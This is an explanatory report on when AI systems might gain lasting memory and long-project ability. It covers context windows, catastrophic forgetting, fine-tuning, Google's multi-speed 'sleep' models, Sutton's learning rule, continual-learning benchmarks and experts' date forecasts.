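# Forecasting when AI will gain lasting memory and carry out long projects

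## What would count as a breakthrough in AI memory and long projects?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire nearly all their knowledge and skill before release. After release, a model learns little that lasts from the work people give it, and some months later the company replaces it with a newer one. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means gaining lasting new abilities from experience after release without losing old ones. Informed people disagree by decades about when AI will have it, and some doubt that useful AI needs it. Their forecasts often also cover a related ability called long-horizon agency, which means pursuing a goal through a long chain of dependent steps with little human help.

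Suppose a small video company hires an AI assistant for six months to cut footage, write captions and keep the accounts. In the first week, the owner explains that the audience dislikes slow openings, that one client always pays late, and that product names should be written without capital letters. The assistant's work improves over the afternoon. The next morning, it starts a new session with no memory of what the owner said and capitalizes the product names again.

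### Weights, context and forgetting

A language model is a network of simple units, and each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network produces useful output. After release, the developer normally keeps the weights fixed, so what a user tells the model does not change them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers may later train on users' feedback, but they do this separately and release the result as a new version.

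The owner's instructions go into the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. A model can get better at a task by using what is in the window, with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, described this happening when he wrote essays with a model passage by passage. Its early suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph from scratch and showed the model his version, the next suggestions could be good. The model lost that grasp of his style when the session ended.

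Many products reduce the problem by storing notes. A chatbot that greets a user by name has looked the name up in a separate database. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

Changing the weights after every session would be the obvious remedy, but training a network on something new can destroy what it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many abilities, so an update that teaches the company's house style might damage the assistant's bookkeeping. Researchers first saw the effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and still disagree about how severe it is. Transformer's article describes it as just as inevitable in modern models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, emphasizes that developers already train language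 models in several stages on very different material, which would fail if each stage erased the one before. That is good evidence about large updates that a developer plans and checks, but weaker evidence about thousands of small updates from unfiltered daily use.

### Three abilities that forecasts run together

People who predict better AI memory may mean that models will hold more text at once, retain what they learn from experience, or finish long projects. Any one of these can improve without the others improving.

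Several companies offer context windows of one to two million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Two million tokens is roughly 25 novels but only about two hours of video, based on the estimate of around a million tokens per hour in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Even a window ten times larger would not carry anything over to the next day. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper on how models store knowledge, what a model acquires in context does not persist once that context is gone.

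One possible route to lasting memory is a context window so large that it never needs to be emptied. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become productive, and Patel's essay considers fitting those six months into context. He objects that this would take too much storage. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, so two million tokens would occupy about 640 gigabytes. Training compressed 15 trillion tokens into the model's 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 0.075 bits per token. Context therefore takes about 35 million times as much space per token. Newer designs need less, but the comparison still fairly illustrates that weights store experience in heavily compressed form, while context keeps something closer to a transcript.

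Lasting learning can also exist without the other two abilities. The Tab feature in the code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit. According to Patel's essay, the model behind it keeps learning from which edits users accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. The model retains what it learns, but it learns the same narrow skill from every user's data and doesn't carry out projects.

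A model can get better at long projects even if it retains nothing after each one. Patel observes that models already solve more ambitious problems over longer stretches as their training improves. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he set a separate test for long projects, which is whether an AI can do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to chase receipts across different websites, email people for missing invoices and send the form to the tax authority. An assistant could pass that test one April and begin the next April knowing nothing about the company. The standard measure of long-horizon agency, the time horizon, doesn't test for lasting memory either. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A model's time horizon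 can double without the model doing any task better the tenth time than the first.

The abilities support one another. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that as tasks grow and chains of reasoning lengthen, context alone cannot hold everything a system needs, so the system relies more on external memory and its weights. If so, progress on long projects will eventually depend on progress in lasting learning, but a forecaster still has to measure them separately.

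### Three criteria for lasting learning

A forecast can be right or wrong only if it has resolution criteria, a stated test of whether the event has happened. Three candidate tests matter most for lasting learning.

| Criterion | What has to happen | Do notes and stored files count? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The weights update during use, without catastrophic forgetting | No |
| (b) | The system improves over months, by any means | Yes |
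| (c) | An AI learns any white-collar job, on the job, as quickly and easily as a person | Yes, if they work well enough |

Criterion (a) is about the mechanism, which takes detailed wording to define. An example is *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?*, a question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. It resolves yes if a model in the top ten of LMArena, a public ranking of models, has a version open to ordinary users that stores new information in its weights. Document retrieval, long context windows and saved conversations do not count. In January 2026 the question's creator noticed that Google already let customers train a small add-on to its Gemini 2.5 models, considered whether a daily version of that service would qualify, and decided that it would not. The creator also added that updates must happen automatically and build on earlier ones.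 The question still has no clause about forgetting, so a model that learned which client pays late but forgot how to do bookkeeping could resolve it yes while failing (a).

Better evidence would come from the procedure in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from context into weights. *Cortex* compares the original model without a source text, the original model with that text in context, and the updated model without it. In the video company's case, the original assistant should get the captions wrong without the owner's instructions and right with the instructions in context. If the updated assistant gets the captions right without the instructions in context, the lesson is stored in its weights. Further tests compare the updated model with the original on unrelated abilities to check for forgetting.

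One reason to require that a model learn by changing its weights is that this might permit a deeper kind of learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that the model could then form new abstractions from experience. Another reason is that changing the weights raises distinct safety problems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. A model whose weights change in use also stops being the model that safety testers examined.

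Criterion (b) ignores the mechanism and looks at the work. The difficulty is to separate learning from talent, since a strong model may do well from the start and never improve. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, handle this by running every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start on each problem. In one of their tasks an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names, and earns more reward the fewer exploratory queries it needs. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The score is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

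normalized gain = (average reward with experience − average reward from a fresh start) ÷ (maximum reward − average reward from a fresh start)

A system that averages 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1.0, has achieved 0.15 of a possible 0.60 improvement, a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window, had a gain of 25.4%, beating every system with dedicated memory software. The same model with a notepad scored 18.2%. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs despite feedback. Each task is a sequence of tens of problems, so even a high score would show (b) only on a small scale, and the models in the study date from April 2026 or earlier.

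Stored notes can clearly produce some improvement. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights attempted 97 tasks four times each. The agents with memory did no better than the agent without it on the first attempt, but they did better on later ones, because the system had saved a verified rule after a failure and retrieved it when the task was repeated. Repeating a task is much easier than six months of varied work, though. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together substitute for on-the-job learning. But *Continual Learning in Transition* describes how memory stores get worse as they grow, because stale documents crowd the search results and low-quality entries pile up. Only a trial that lasts months could settle (b).

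Criterion (c) comes from Patel's June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He asks for AI that "learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly ..." in "any white collar work". His example is an AI video editor that, after six months on the job, understands his preferences, his channel and his audience as deeply and usefully as a human editor would. The natural evidence would be paired trials across many occupations, in which a person and an AI start the same job on the same day and get the same feedback. Patel does not specify how many occupations would be enough, who would judge, or how the AI must learn, although he expects notes to fail the test. He compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then giving written advice to the next student, who has never touched the instrument.

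The video company's assistant could easily meet (b) but fail (a) and (c). Suppose it writes up its mistakes every evening and reads the file every morning, and by the sixth month the owner corrects half as many captions as in the first. It meets (b) because it has improved over months, but fails (a) because its weights haven't changed since it arrived. It also fails (c) if a human trainee would have reached the same standard in three weeks and picked up a feel for pacing that nobody wrote down.

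Published definitions often fit more than one of these categories. A small survey of AI safety researchers, published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, treated an agent as an effective continual learner to the extent that it undergoes lasting updates while in use, learns new capabilities from them efficiently, and does not catastrophically forget the ones it has. Two commenters objected that this seemed to require weight updates, and so to exclude a model that writes skills for itself as text. Another respondent thought the definition was too loose to support any prediction. In the final version, the organizers made clear that changes to context, stored memories, tools and surrounding software also count. A forecast based on the objectors' reading is about something close to (a), while one based on the organizers' reading is closer to (b).

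Prediction markets have the same problem. Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* would resolve to yes for a new method that lets models handle long contexts better, if the method is conceptual, widely accepted and in public use. A model could use such a method and still remember nothing from one day to the next. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes "a significant advance in continual learning", meaning that a model should remember facts or skills over a long period as a human does. One trader complained that nobody could tell what score would be enough on a benchmark that another trader had posted.

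### Medians and distributions

In a probability distribution over dates, a forecaster assigns a probability to the event happening in each possible year and to it never happening, and these add up to 100%. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened.

Patel presents his dates as 50/50 bets and calls the distributions behind them "super wide". His date for (c) is 2032. Other forecasters give probabilities for more than one date. One researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, did this for tasks from their own job, and counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough to use in practice.

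Any AI that meets (c) also meets (b), so a consistent forecaster's median date for (b) cannot be later than the median for (c). The criteria don't determine where (a) falls in this order. Weight updates could come early, in a form too weak to be much use, or they could come last, if notes work so well that companies see no need for them.

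## How near are the technical routes to lasting memory?

Commercial assistants already keep notes outside the model. Researchers are also trying to put experience into the weights through repeated training, networks whose parts learn at different speeds, and a new learning rule. These methods have so far worked mainly on narrow tasks or small models.

### Longer context, notes and retrieval

A language model reads its context through attention, an operation that compares each token with every token before it. A text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. The model also keeps a working memory of each token in the KV cache, which grows in proportion to the length of the text. O'Neill and Partridge (2026) point out in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that the cache soon takes up more memory than the model's weights.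 For Llama 3 70B, whose weights fill 140 gigabytes, that happens at about 440,000 tokens.

Agents that work for a long time therefore compact their context. When the context nears a set limit, the model writes a summary, and the software opens a new window with the summary in place of the full record. Epoch AI sets the limit at 250,000 tokens for most of the models it runs on a card-game benchmark. The weakness of this method is that the model writes the summary before it is clear which details later work will need. A summary of the video company's first week would probably mention the client who pays late, but it might omit why the owner rejected a particular cut.

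Some researchers have tried to replace the written summary with a learned one. The Cartridges method trains a compact KV cache on questions and answers that the model generates about a text, without changing the model's weights. State-space models compress all their input into a state of fixed size, but O'Neill and Partridge note that the usual state, a grid of 128 by 128 numbers, can take only 128 separate updates before perfect recall becomes impossible. The competitive models of this type keep some ordinary attention layers, so their memory use still grows with the length of the text.

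Notes and skill files avoid the size limit because they are stored on disk. After a task, the agent writes down a fact, a lesson or a procedure. Before a later task, search software finds entries that look relevant and copies them into the context. Meta researchers introduced this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020, and according to Transformer, everyone now uses it.

Such notes help, but adding specialized software to manage them often doesn't. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models over 346 rounds of simulated work, using two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory). Every model scored higher with any form of memory than with none. But when the experimenters added specialized memory software to a harness that already kept notes, the score fell in 11 of 50 comparisons. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gave agents five series of 100 related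 subtasks and let them revise a library of skills after each subtask. Working through a series in order generally improved results, but the size of the improvement varied widely between models and subjects.

Written memory can produce its own version of forgetting. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) followed a coding agent that stored repair instructions over 12 rounds of work. An instruction that helped with one family of bugs could hurt on another, because the agent consulted the same store for both. Filing the instructions by family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of 27 runs, the agent with filed instructions beat one with a shared store by 0.063 and one that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared store was slightly worse than no updates at all.

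That problem looks fixable, since a better filing system already helped. A harder limit is that written advice can't fully convey a skill, as in Patel's saxophone comparison. The model also has to reread its notes every time.

### Repeated fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new examples. The most popular way to do it cheaply is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is a grid of weights, the adapted model uses

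*W* + *B* × *A*

where *A* and *B* are two thin grids that training adjusts. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. With thin grids eight numbers wide, LoRA trains only about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. Transformer's article compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which suit small amendments but would never turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Successive lessons also share the same small grids, so a new one can still disturb an old one.

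O'Neill and Partridge consider continual learning essentially solved for a narrow task with plenty of data. A company can collect examples as they arrive and retrain whenever the work changes. Cursor's Tab feature learns roughly this way. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the researcher Khurram Javed explains that Cursor pools data from many users into one large update, which limits the damage any single example can do. A person who wants to teach a private copy of a model something specific has only a single stream of experience. Javed says that updating the whole model on one example from that stream destroys much of what it had learned.

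O'Neill and Partridge give two reasons why an assistant that works like an employee is harder to train than a model that summarizes documents. Nobody can list all the assistant's duties in advance, so nobody can test whether an update has damaged one of them. The assistant may also have to follow an instruction forever after receiving it once, whereas the summarizing model sees thousands of similar examples. They conclude that continual learning gets harder as a model becomes more general, and they expect thousands of specialized models to replace one that learns everything. They have an interest in that conclusion because their employer, Baseten, sells the infrastructure for serving such models, but the argument behind it still has force. It comes from Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, and concerns the internal signals that pass between parts of a network.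 If an update changes the signal one part sends but not how another part processes it, the two parts no longer work together correctly. An update can therefore damage more abilities when more of them depend on the same signal.

In September 2026, Millidge still regarded continual learning as an open problem. When Patel (2026) asked him in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* what technical failure could prevent superintelligence by 2036, he named unsolved continual learning as one possibility, though he thought such a failure unlikely.

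How much a model forgets depends largely on how developers train it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. Training penalizes it heavily for giving any of them a low probability, so it shifts probability toward the new examples and away from whatever the batch leaves out. O'Neill and Partridge cite research by the AI company Thinking Machines in which even supervised training on a model's own outputs made it worse. Any finite batch differs slightly from the model's full range of behavior, and repeated training amplifies the difference. Many small updates can therefore add up to serious forgetting, even if each looks harmless.

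Reinforcement learning forgets less because the model practices on its own attempts and training rewards the good ones. One experiment that O'Neill and Partridge describe trained models on seven tasks in sequence. Supervised fine-tuning caused significant forgetting, while reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities almost entirely. The mathematics shows why, and also why the method adds little knowledge. Developers usually penalize the model for drifting away from its starting point. With that penalty, the ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

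(original probability) × exp(reward ÷ *β*)

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the video company's assistant already writes product names without capitals in 10% of captions, a correct caption earns a reward of 1, and *β* is 0.2. The formula multiplies the weight of correct captions by about 148, and their share rises from 10% to 94%. Now suppose the assistant has to learn a client's new account code, which it would guess once in ten million attempts. The same multiplication brings it only to about 15 in a million, and in practice the model would almost never produce the right code, so training would have nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning brings out what a model can already do, but it can't easily teach it a fact that it has no way to guess.

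Developers can combine methods. Thinking Machines first trained a model on new material, which damaged its ability to follow instructions, and then restored that ability by having the model practice while a fixed teacher model graded its outputs. Sparse memory fine-tuning updates only the memory slots that respond much more to the new material than to ordinary text. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, proposes that a model could direct its updates more precisely if it worked out from context what kind of task it faced. All of these methods limit interference between lessons, but O'Neill and Partridge doubt that any of them removes it, because networks generalize by reusing the same features across many tasks, and an update that avoids shared features loses some of that ability to generalize.

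Personal weights are also expensive to run. A data center normally uses one copy of a model to answer many users at once, so each reading of the weights serves all of them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that an individual with a separate version might use computing power more than a hundred times less efficiently. A large company could spread the cost over its staff, which may be why the start-up Engram is aiming at teams. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram intends to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model can draw on the kind of company knowledge a long-serving employee has.

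### Networks that learn at several speeds

An ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, has two kinds of memory. Attention responds to each new token, while the feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model learned in training, stay fixed once training ends. Google researchers have been trying to add memory that changes at rates between these two extremes.

Their Titans design, first published in December 2024, places a small memory network beside a frozen main model. The small network changes its own weights as it reads, and changes them most when something surprises it. In simplified form, its weights *M* and a running measure of surprise *S* follow two rules:

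new *S* = *η* × old *S* − *θ* × gradient

new *M* = (1 − *α*) × old *M* + new *S*

The gradient shows how wrong the memory was about the latest token and how to correct it. The term with *η* carries earlier surprise forward, so the network also stores what comes just after a surprising event, and *α* makes old contents fade. O'Neill and Partridge consider this a principled way to decide what to remember, but also partly a rediscovery of the recurrent networks that came before transformers.

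*Nested Learning*, the 2025 Google paper, generalized the idea. Its model, HOPE, passes text through a chain of blocks that each update at a different rate. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. The fast blocks adapt to new material while the slow ones retain older knowledge. HOPE beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, and the researchers wrote that their approach "offers a robust foundation for closing the gap" between forgetful language models and the human ability to keep learning.

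Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work on HOPE was "not a breakthrough". He said the idea had been around before and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". People still had to feed the model neatly packaged data and arrange which parts would update when. Liu also worried that several learning systems running side by side would be hard to control, because nobody could tell which one had made a mistake. He thought human-level learning would require a system to gather its own training data from arbitrary experience, work out what problem it faced, and learn from it without overwriting earlier lessons. Google's tests had measured how well HOPE retained information, but not whether it could pick up new skills in a real setting. The model was also small, with 760 million to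 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. When an investor asked how far the work went toward continual learning, Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, said it might be enough, "but I doubt that". In a later paper, *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) concede much of Liu's point about forgetting. They write that HOPE can only postpone forgetting, because it has to fit new knowledge into the same number of weights, and that forgetting can still happen when all the blocks update at the same time.

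Their remedy is a "sleep" phase in which the model stops taking in new material and reorganizes what it has. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented it to a wider audience on October 27, 2026. Whenever a fast block is due to update, the model goes through these steps:

1. It calculates the update but does not apply it yet.
2. It activates a small set of unused weights in the next, slower block.
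3. It trains only those new weights, until a version of the model that includes the pending update gives the same answers as the current version.
4. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

The slower block now holds what the fast block was about to lose, and its older weights have not changed. In the "dreaming" stage that follows, the model writes practice examples based on recent material. A separate copy of the model trains on each example, and the system rewards examples that improve the copy's performance.

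In the clearest test of lasting memory, models answered questions about encyclopedia passages they had trained on but could no longer see. The results are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the text | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL, an earlier method that writes its own training data | 46.7 | 43.2 |
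| Sleep, with four memory speeds | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Sleep did best, but most of its advantage over plain fine-tuning comes from the practice examples, which SEAL already used. It beat SEAL by two to three percentage points. After 200 passages, far fewer than an employee reads in six months, the model had achieved about 21% of the available improvement.

A translation test gives better evidence about forgetting. The researchers taught models two languages missing from their original training, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of its gains once it had to handle both. Models using either supervised fine-tuning or Cartridges forgot at least one language badly. HOPE with three stages of sleep did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. However, two languages make a short sequence,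 and the models in all the paper's experiments had between 1 and 8 billion weights. In another test, of abstract puzzles, the success rate was 80% with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL, but that test had only eight held-out tasks, chosen after the researchers removed ones the model couldn't solve under standard settings.

Sleep also needs spare capacity, because the slower blocks gain weights with each cycle. The researchers suggest building those weights into the model in advance and activating them as needed. The supply would then be finite, and nobody has shown how long it would last in daily use. Dreaming partly answers Liu's objection, because the model generates its own practice material, but people still choose the passages and the test of whether a dream was useful.

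Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) separately tested a similar idea in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*. Their model went over its recent context several times, stored the result in fast-changing weights, and then cleared its KV cache. More passes improved its performance, especially on problems that needed deeper reasoning. The experiments, which used artificial puzzles and mathematics problems, show that this "sleep" can compress a context usefully, but they don't test whether a skill lasts for months.

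### A learning rule that protects old knowledge

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field has been solving the wrong problem by training models once and then freezing them. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and described a two-part cure.

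The first part gives every weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. In standard training, one setting usually governs the whole network. Under Sutton's proposal, each weight *w* changes by

new *w* = old *w* − (its own step size) × gradient

and the network learns the step sizes as well as the weights. Most would become tiny, which would protect old knowledge, while a few would stay large so that new lessons had somewhere to go.

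The second part is continual backpropagation, an algorithm that Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*. Standard training starts with random weights and gradually uses up their variety, which makes it harder for the network to learn anything new. Continual backpropagation keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and ordinary training then shows which of them are useful. The algorithm mainly preserves the ability to learn, so most of the protection against forgetting would have to come from the step sizes.

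Developers can't apply this method to existing models. Javed explains that the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires knowledge, so someone would need to train a new foundation model from scratch. Many researchers explored related ideas in limited settings between 2016 and 2018, but Javed says nobody has tried them in the general case of a single stream of experience. Sutton hopes to combine the two parts well "in the next couple years". Until Oak Lab or someone else trains a large model this way, the claim that forgetting is curable rests on an argument and smaller experiments.

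O'Neill and Partridge doubt that learning to learn is necessary. They argue that evolution gave people most of their learning procedure, and that engineers could likewise design a fixed procedure for moving experience into weights. If they are right, progress could come from additions to today's models, whereas on Sutton and Javed's view a laboratory would first have to risk a very expensive training run on a method that nobody has proved at scale.

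### How researchers measure progress

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), scored AI models on ten broad abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for long-term memory storage. The scores reflect how little this ability changed between two generations of models that differed greatly in other ways, but a zero can't show whether a system has begun to improve.

Newer benchmarks give agents a sequence of related problems and test whether they improve. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) observe in *AGENTCL* that most earlier tests examined whether a model could find and reason about facts in long conversations or documents. Their benchmark lets experimenters control how tasks in coding, research and language reasoning relate to one another, so they can test whether an agent combines lessons from different tasks and whether irrelevant experience makes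 it perform worse.

Continual Learning Bench, which supplied the gain formula in the previous section, has the most informative published scores. Asawa and colleagues included a task only if systems start well below the maximum score, the problems share a hidden structure, and feedback lets the agent discover that structure. In one task, an agent receives 90 radio scans and must report after each one which parts of the band are in use, including parts whose transmitter is temporarily silent. A system without memory sees only the current scan, so it misses the silent transmitters.

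| System | Gain from experience | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4 with Mem0, a memory retrieval system | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full history in context | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history in context | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| GPT-5.4 with ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |

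Opus 4.7 is a larger and more expensive model than Sonnet 4.6, yet it gained no more from experience, although the margins of error overlap. These results are averages, and gains varied widely between tasks. Claude Code had a gain of 65.1% in predicting sales, while the top-ranked system learned almost nothing about poker opponents, an unfamiliar codebase or the disease studies. Asawa and colleagues also measured separately how well systems carried old lessons into a changed environment and how quickly they learned after the change. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at carrying lessons over, but the full-history systems adapted faster. ACE carried over almost none of its lessons.

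These scores are weak evidence about late 2026. Snorkel AI, which hosts the leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on another of its benchmarks, but Sonnet 4.6 still leads this one. Epoch AI used to publish charts of how models improved over repeated plays of its card game, but since September 2026 it has analyzed those experiments internally. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes weights, so nobody can compare their results directly with Google's sleep experiments.

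*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) reports results for somewhat newer models. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks covering 89 occupational roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one example, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a computer chip design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the repairs, checks their security, and writes a notice for customers that draws on the earlier work. The agents kept notes and skills from task to task, while their weights stayed fixed.

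Claude Opus 5 passed 42.2% of levels with one attempt at each, and 47.7% when it could see where it had failed and try once more. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% and 33.2% under the same conditions. With the second attempt, Opus 5 cleared the first level in 85.8% of tasks but finished all five in only 23.3%. Scores also depended heavily on the harness. Six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in one harness and 16.8% in another, with the same weights in both.

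The 47.7% reflects both learning and general competence, and the gain from a second attempt comes partly from the chance to correct a mistake. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that separating these effects would require another run with the agent's memory wiped before each task, and they haven't published one. The grading is also strict, since an agent must satisfy every item on a list averaging 27 items per level. The automated grader agreed with people on 96.9% of items, which leaves almost one disagreement per level on average, and that could be enough to fail good work. The results therefore show that agents still struggle with connected assignments, but not how much of the difficulty comes from poor memory.

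*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) applies the same kind of test to machine learning research. An agent works through a series of projects on a fixed budget, forming hypotheses and running code. The experimenters measure how the material it kept from earlier projects affects its starting point, its search and its final result.

### Which criteria each route could meet

The table judges each route against the three criteria for lasting learning, on the evidence to December 2026.

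| Route | (a) Weights update in use | (b) Improvement over months | (c) Learns any job like a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, notes and retrieval | No, by definition | Likely first; small gains already | Only if text can capture tacit skill |
| Repeated fine-tuning and LoRA | Close for narrow tasks | Yes where data is plentiful | Needs learning from single examples |
| Fast and slow weights, with sleep | Designed for it; shown up to 8 billion weights | Plausible, but untested over months | No direct evidence |
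| Sutton and Javed's learning rule | The aim; no large model yet | Untested at scale | The aim; furthest from a product |

Notes and retrieval have the best chance of meeting (b) soon, because companies can improve them without retraining a model, and the large differences between harnesses suggest much room for improvement. Fine-tuning could meet a loose version of (a) at almost any time. Cursor already updates a model from its users' behavior, and a forecaster who accepts a narrow model might say the event has happened. Fast and slow weights offer the most direct route to a general model that learns from one person's daily work. The next informative result would be a demonstration that a model many times larger than 8 billion weights can keep its old abilities through hundreds of sleep cycles.

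Criterion (c) requires AI that can learn any job, but a separate copy could learn each one, just as different people do. This weakens the argument that learning takes more resources in a general system. Each copy would still have to keep its initial general competence and learn from an instruction it heard only once. Notes can already preserve such an instruction, while weight-based methods have a better chance of turning months of practice into skill. A system that combined them might meet (c) before any single route did, although no one has yet published a test of such a system over months of real work.

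## Why do experts' dates range from 2026 to the late 2030s?

Since June 2025, at least six well-known people in AI have publicly predicted when AI will be capable of lasting learning. The earliest date is 2026 and the latest range ends in 2045, but most of the six were predicting different events.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave the earliest date. In December 2025 he predicted that continual learning would "probably" be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Transformer quotes him without the "probably", which makes him sound more certain than he was. He didn't define "satisfying", and with less than a month of 2026 left, his prediction could come true only under a loose definition.

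Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the summer of 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he saw a "good chance" that a single model would learn on the job within a year or two. Patel then asked when an AI would be as good an editor for him as a human, if each had worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, which he put at roughly 50/50, and was 95% to 99% sure that it would happen within ten.

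In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would meet criterion (c), learning any white-collar job as well as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in a comment that he saw a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that several failings kept AI agents from doing an employee's work, including poor computer use and the lack of continual learning. He thought fixing them all would take about a decade. When Patel asked why ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy said that the problems felt solvable but difficult, and that he had watched people make predictions for about 15 years and seen how they turned out. A month later, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence,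 told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a human was "5 to 20" years away.

| Speaker | When they spoke | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | Probably 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | AI editor as good as a person after six months on the job | About 50% within one to three years; 95–99% by 2036 |
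| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Criterion (c) | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Criterion (c) | 50% by 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can do an employee's work | About 2035 |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a human | 2030 to 2045 |

Only Kokotajlo and Patel gave medians for the same event, and their dates are about four years apart. Karpathy's estimate of a decade covers everything on his list, so continual learning alone could arrive much sooner without proving him wrong. The midpoint of Sutskever's range is 2038, but he didn't say how likely he thought any part of the range was. Amodei was answering a question about one job, whereas (c) covers all white-collar work.

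Patel also spread his odds unevenly around his median date. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to existing models, but GPT-1 had appeared only seven years earlier, and he thought another seven could well produce a method. After that, he expected the yearly odds to fall. Companies had been increasing the computing power used to train their best models more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. He expected limits on chips, electricity and money to end that growth around 2030, after which progress would have to come mostly from new ideas. He therefore thought success could come in the 2020s but might also take until the 2040s.

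### Are notes and context enough?

Many people who expect an early date think that models can learn on the job without changing their weights. Patel used his saxophone comparison to argue the opposite, that no set of written instructions can replace practice. In his own work, he found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement from earlier in a session because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change. He expected summaries to work even less well outside programming, where less of the job is text.

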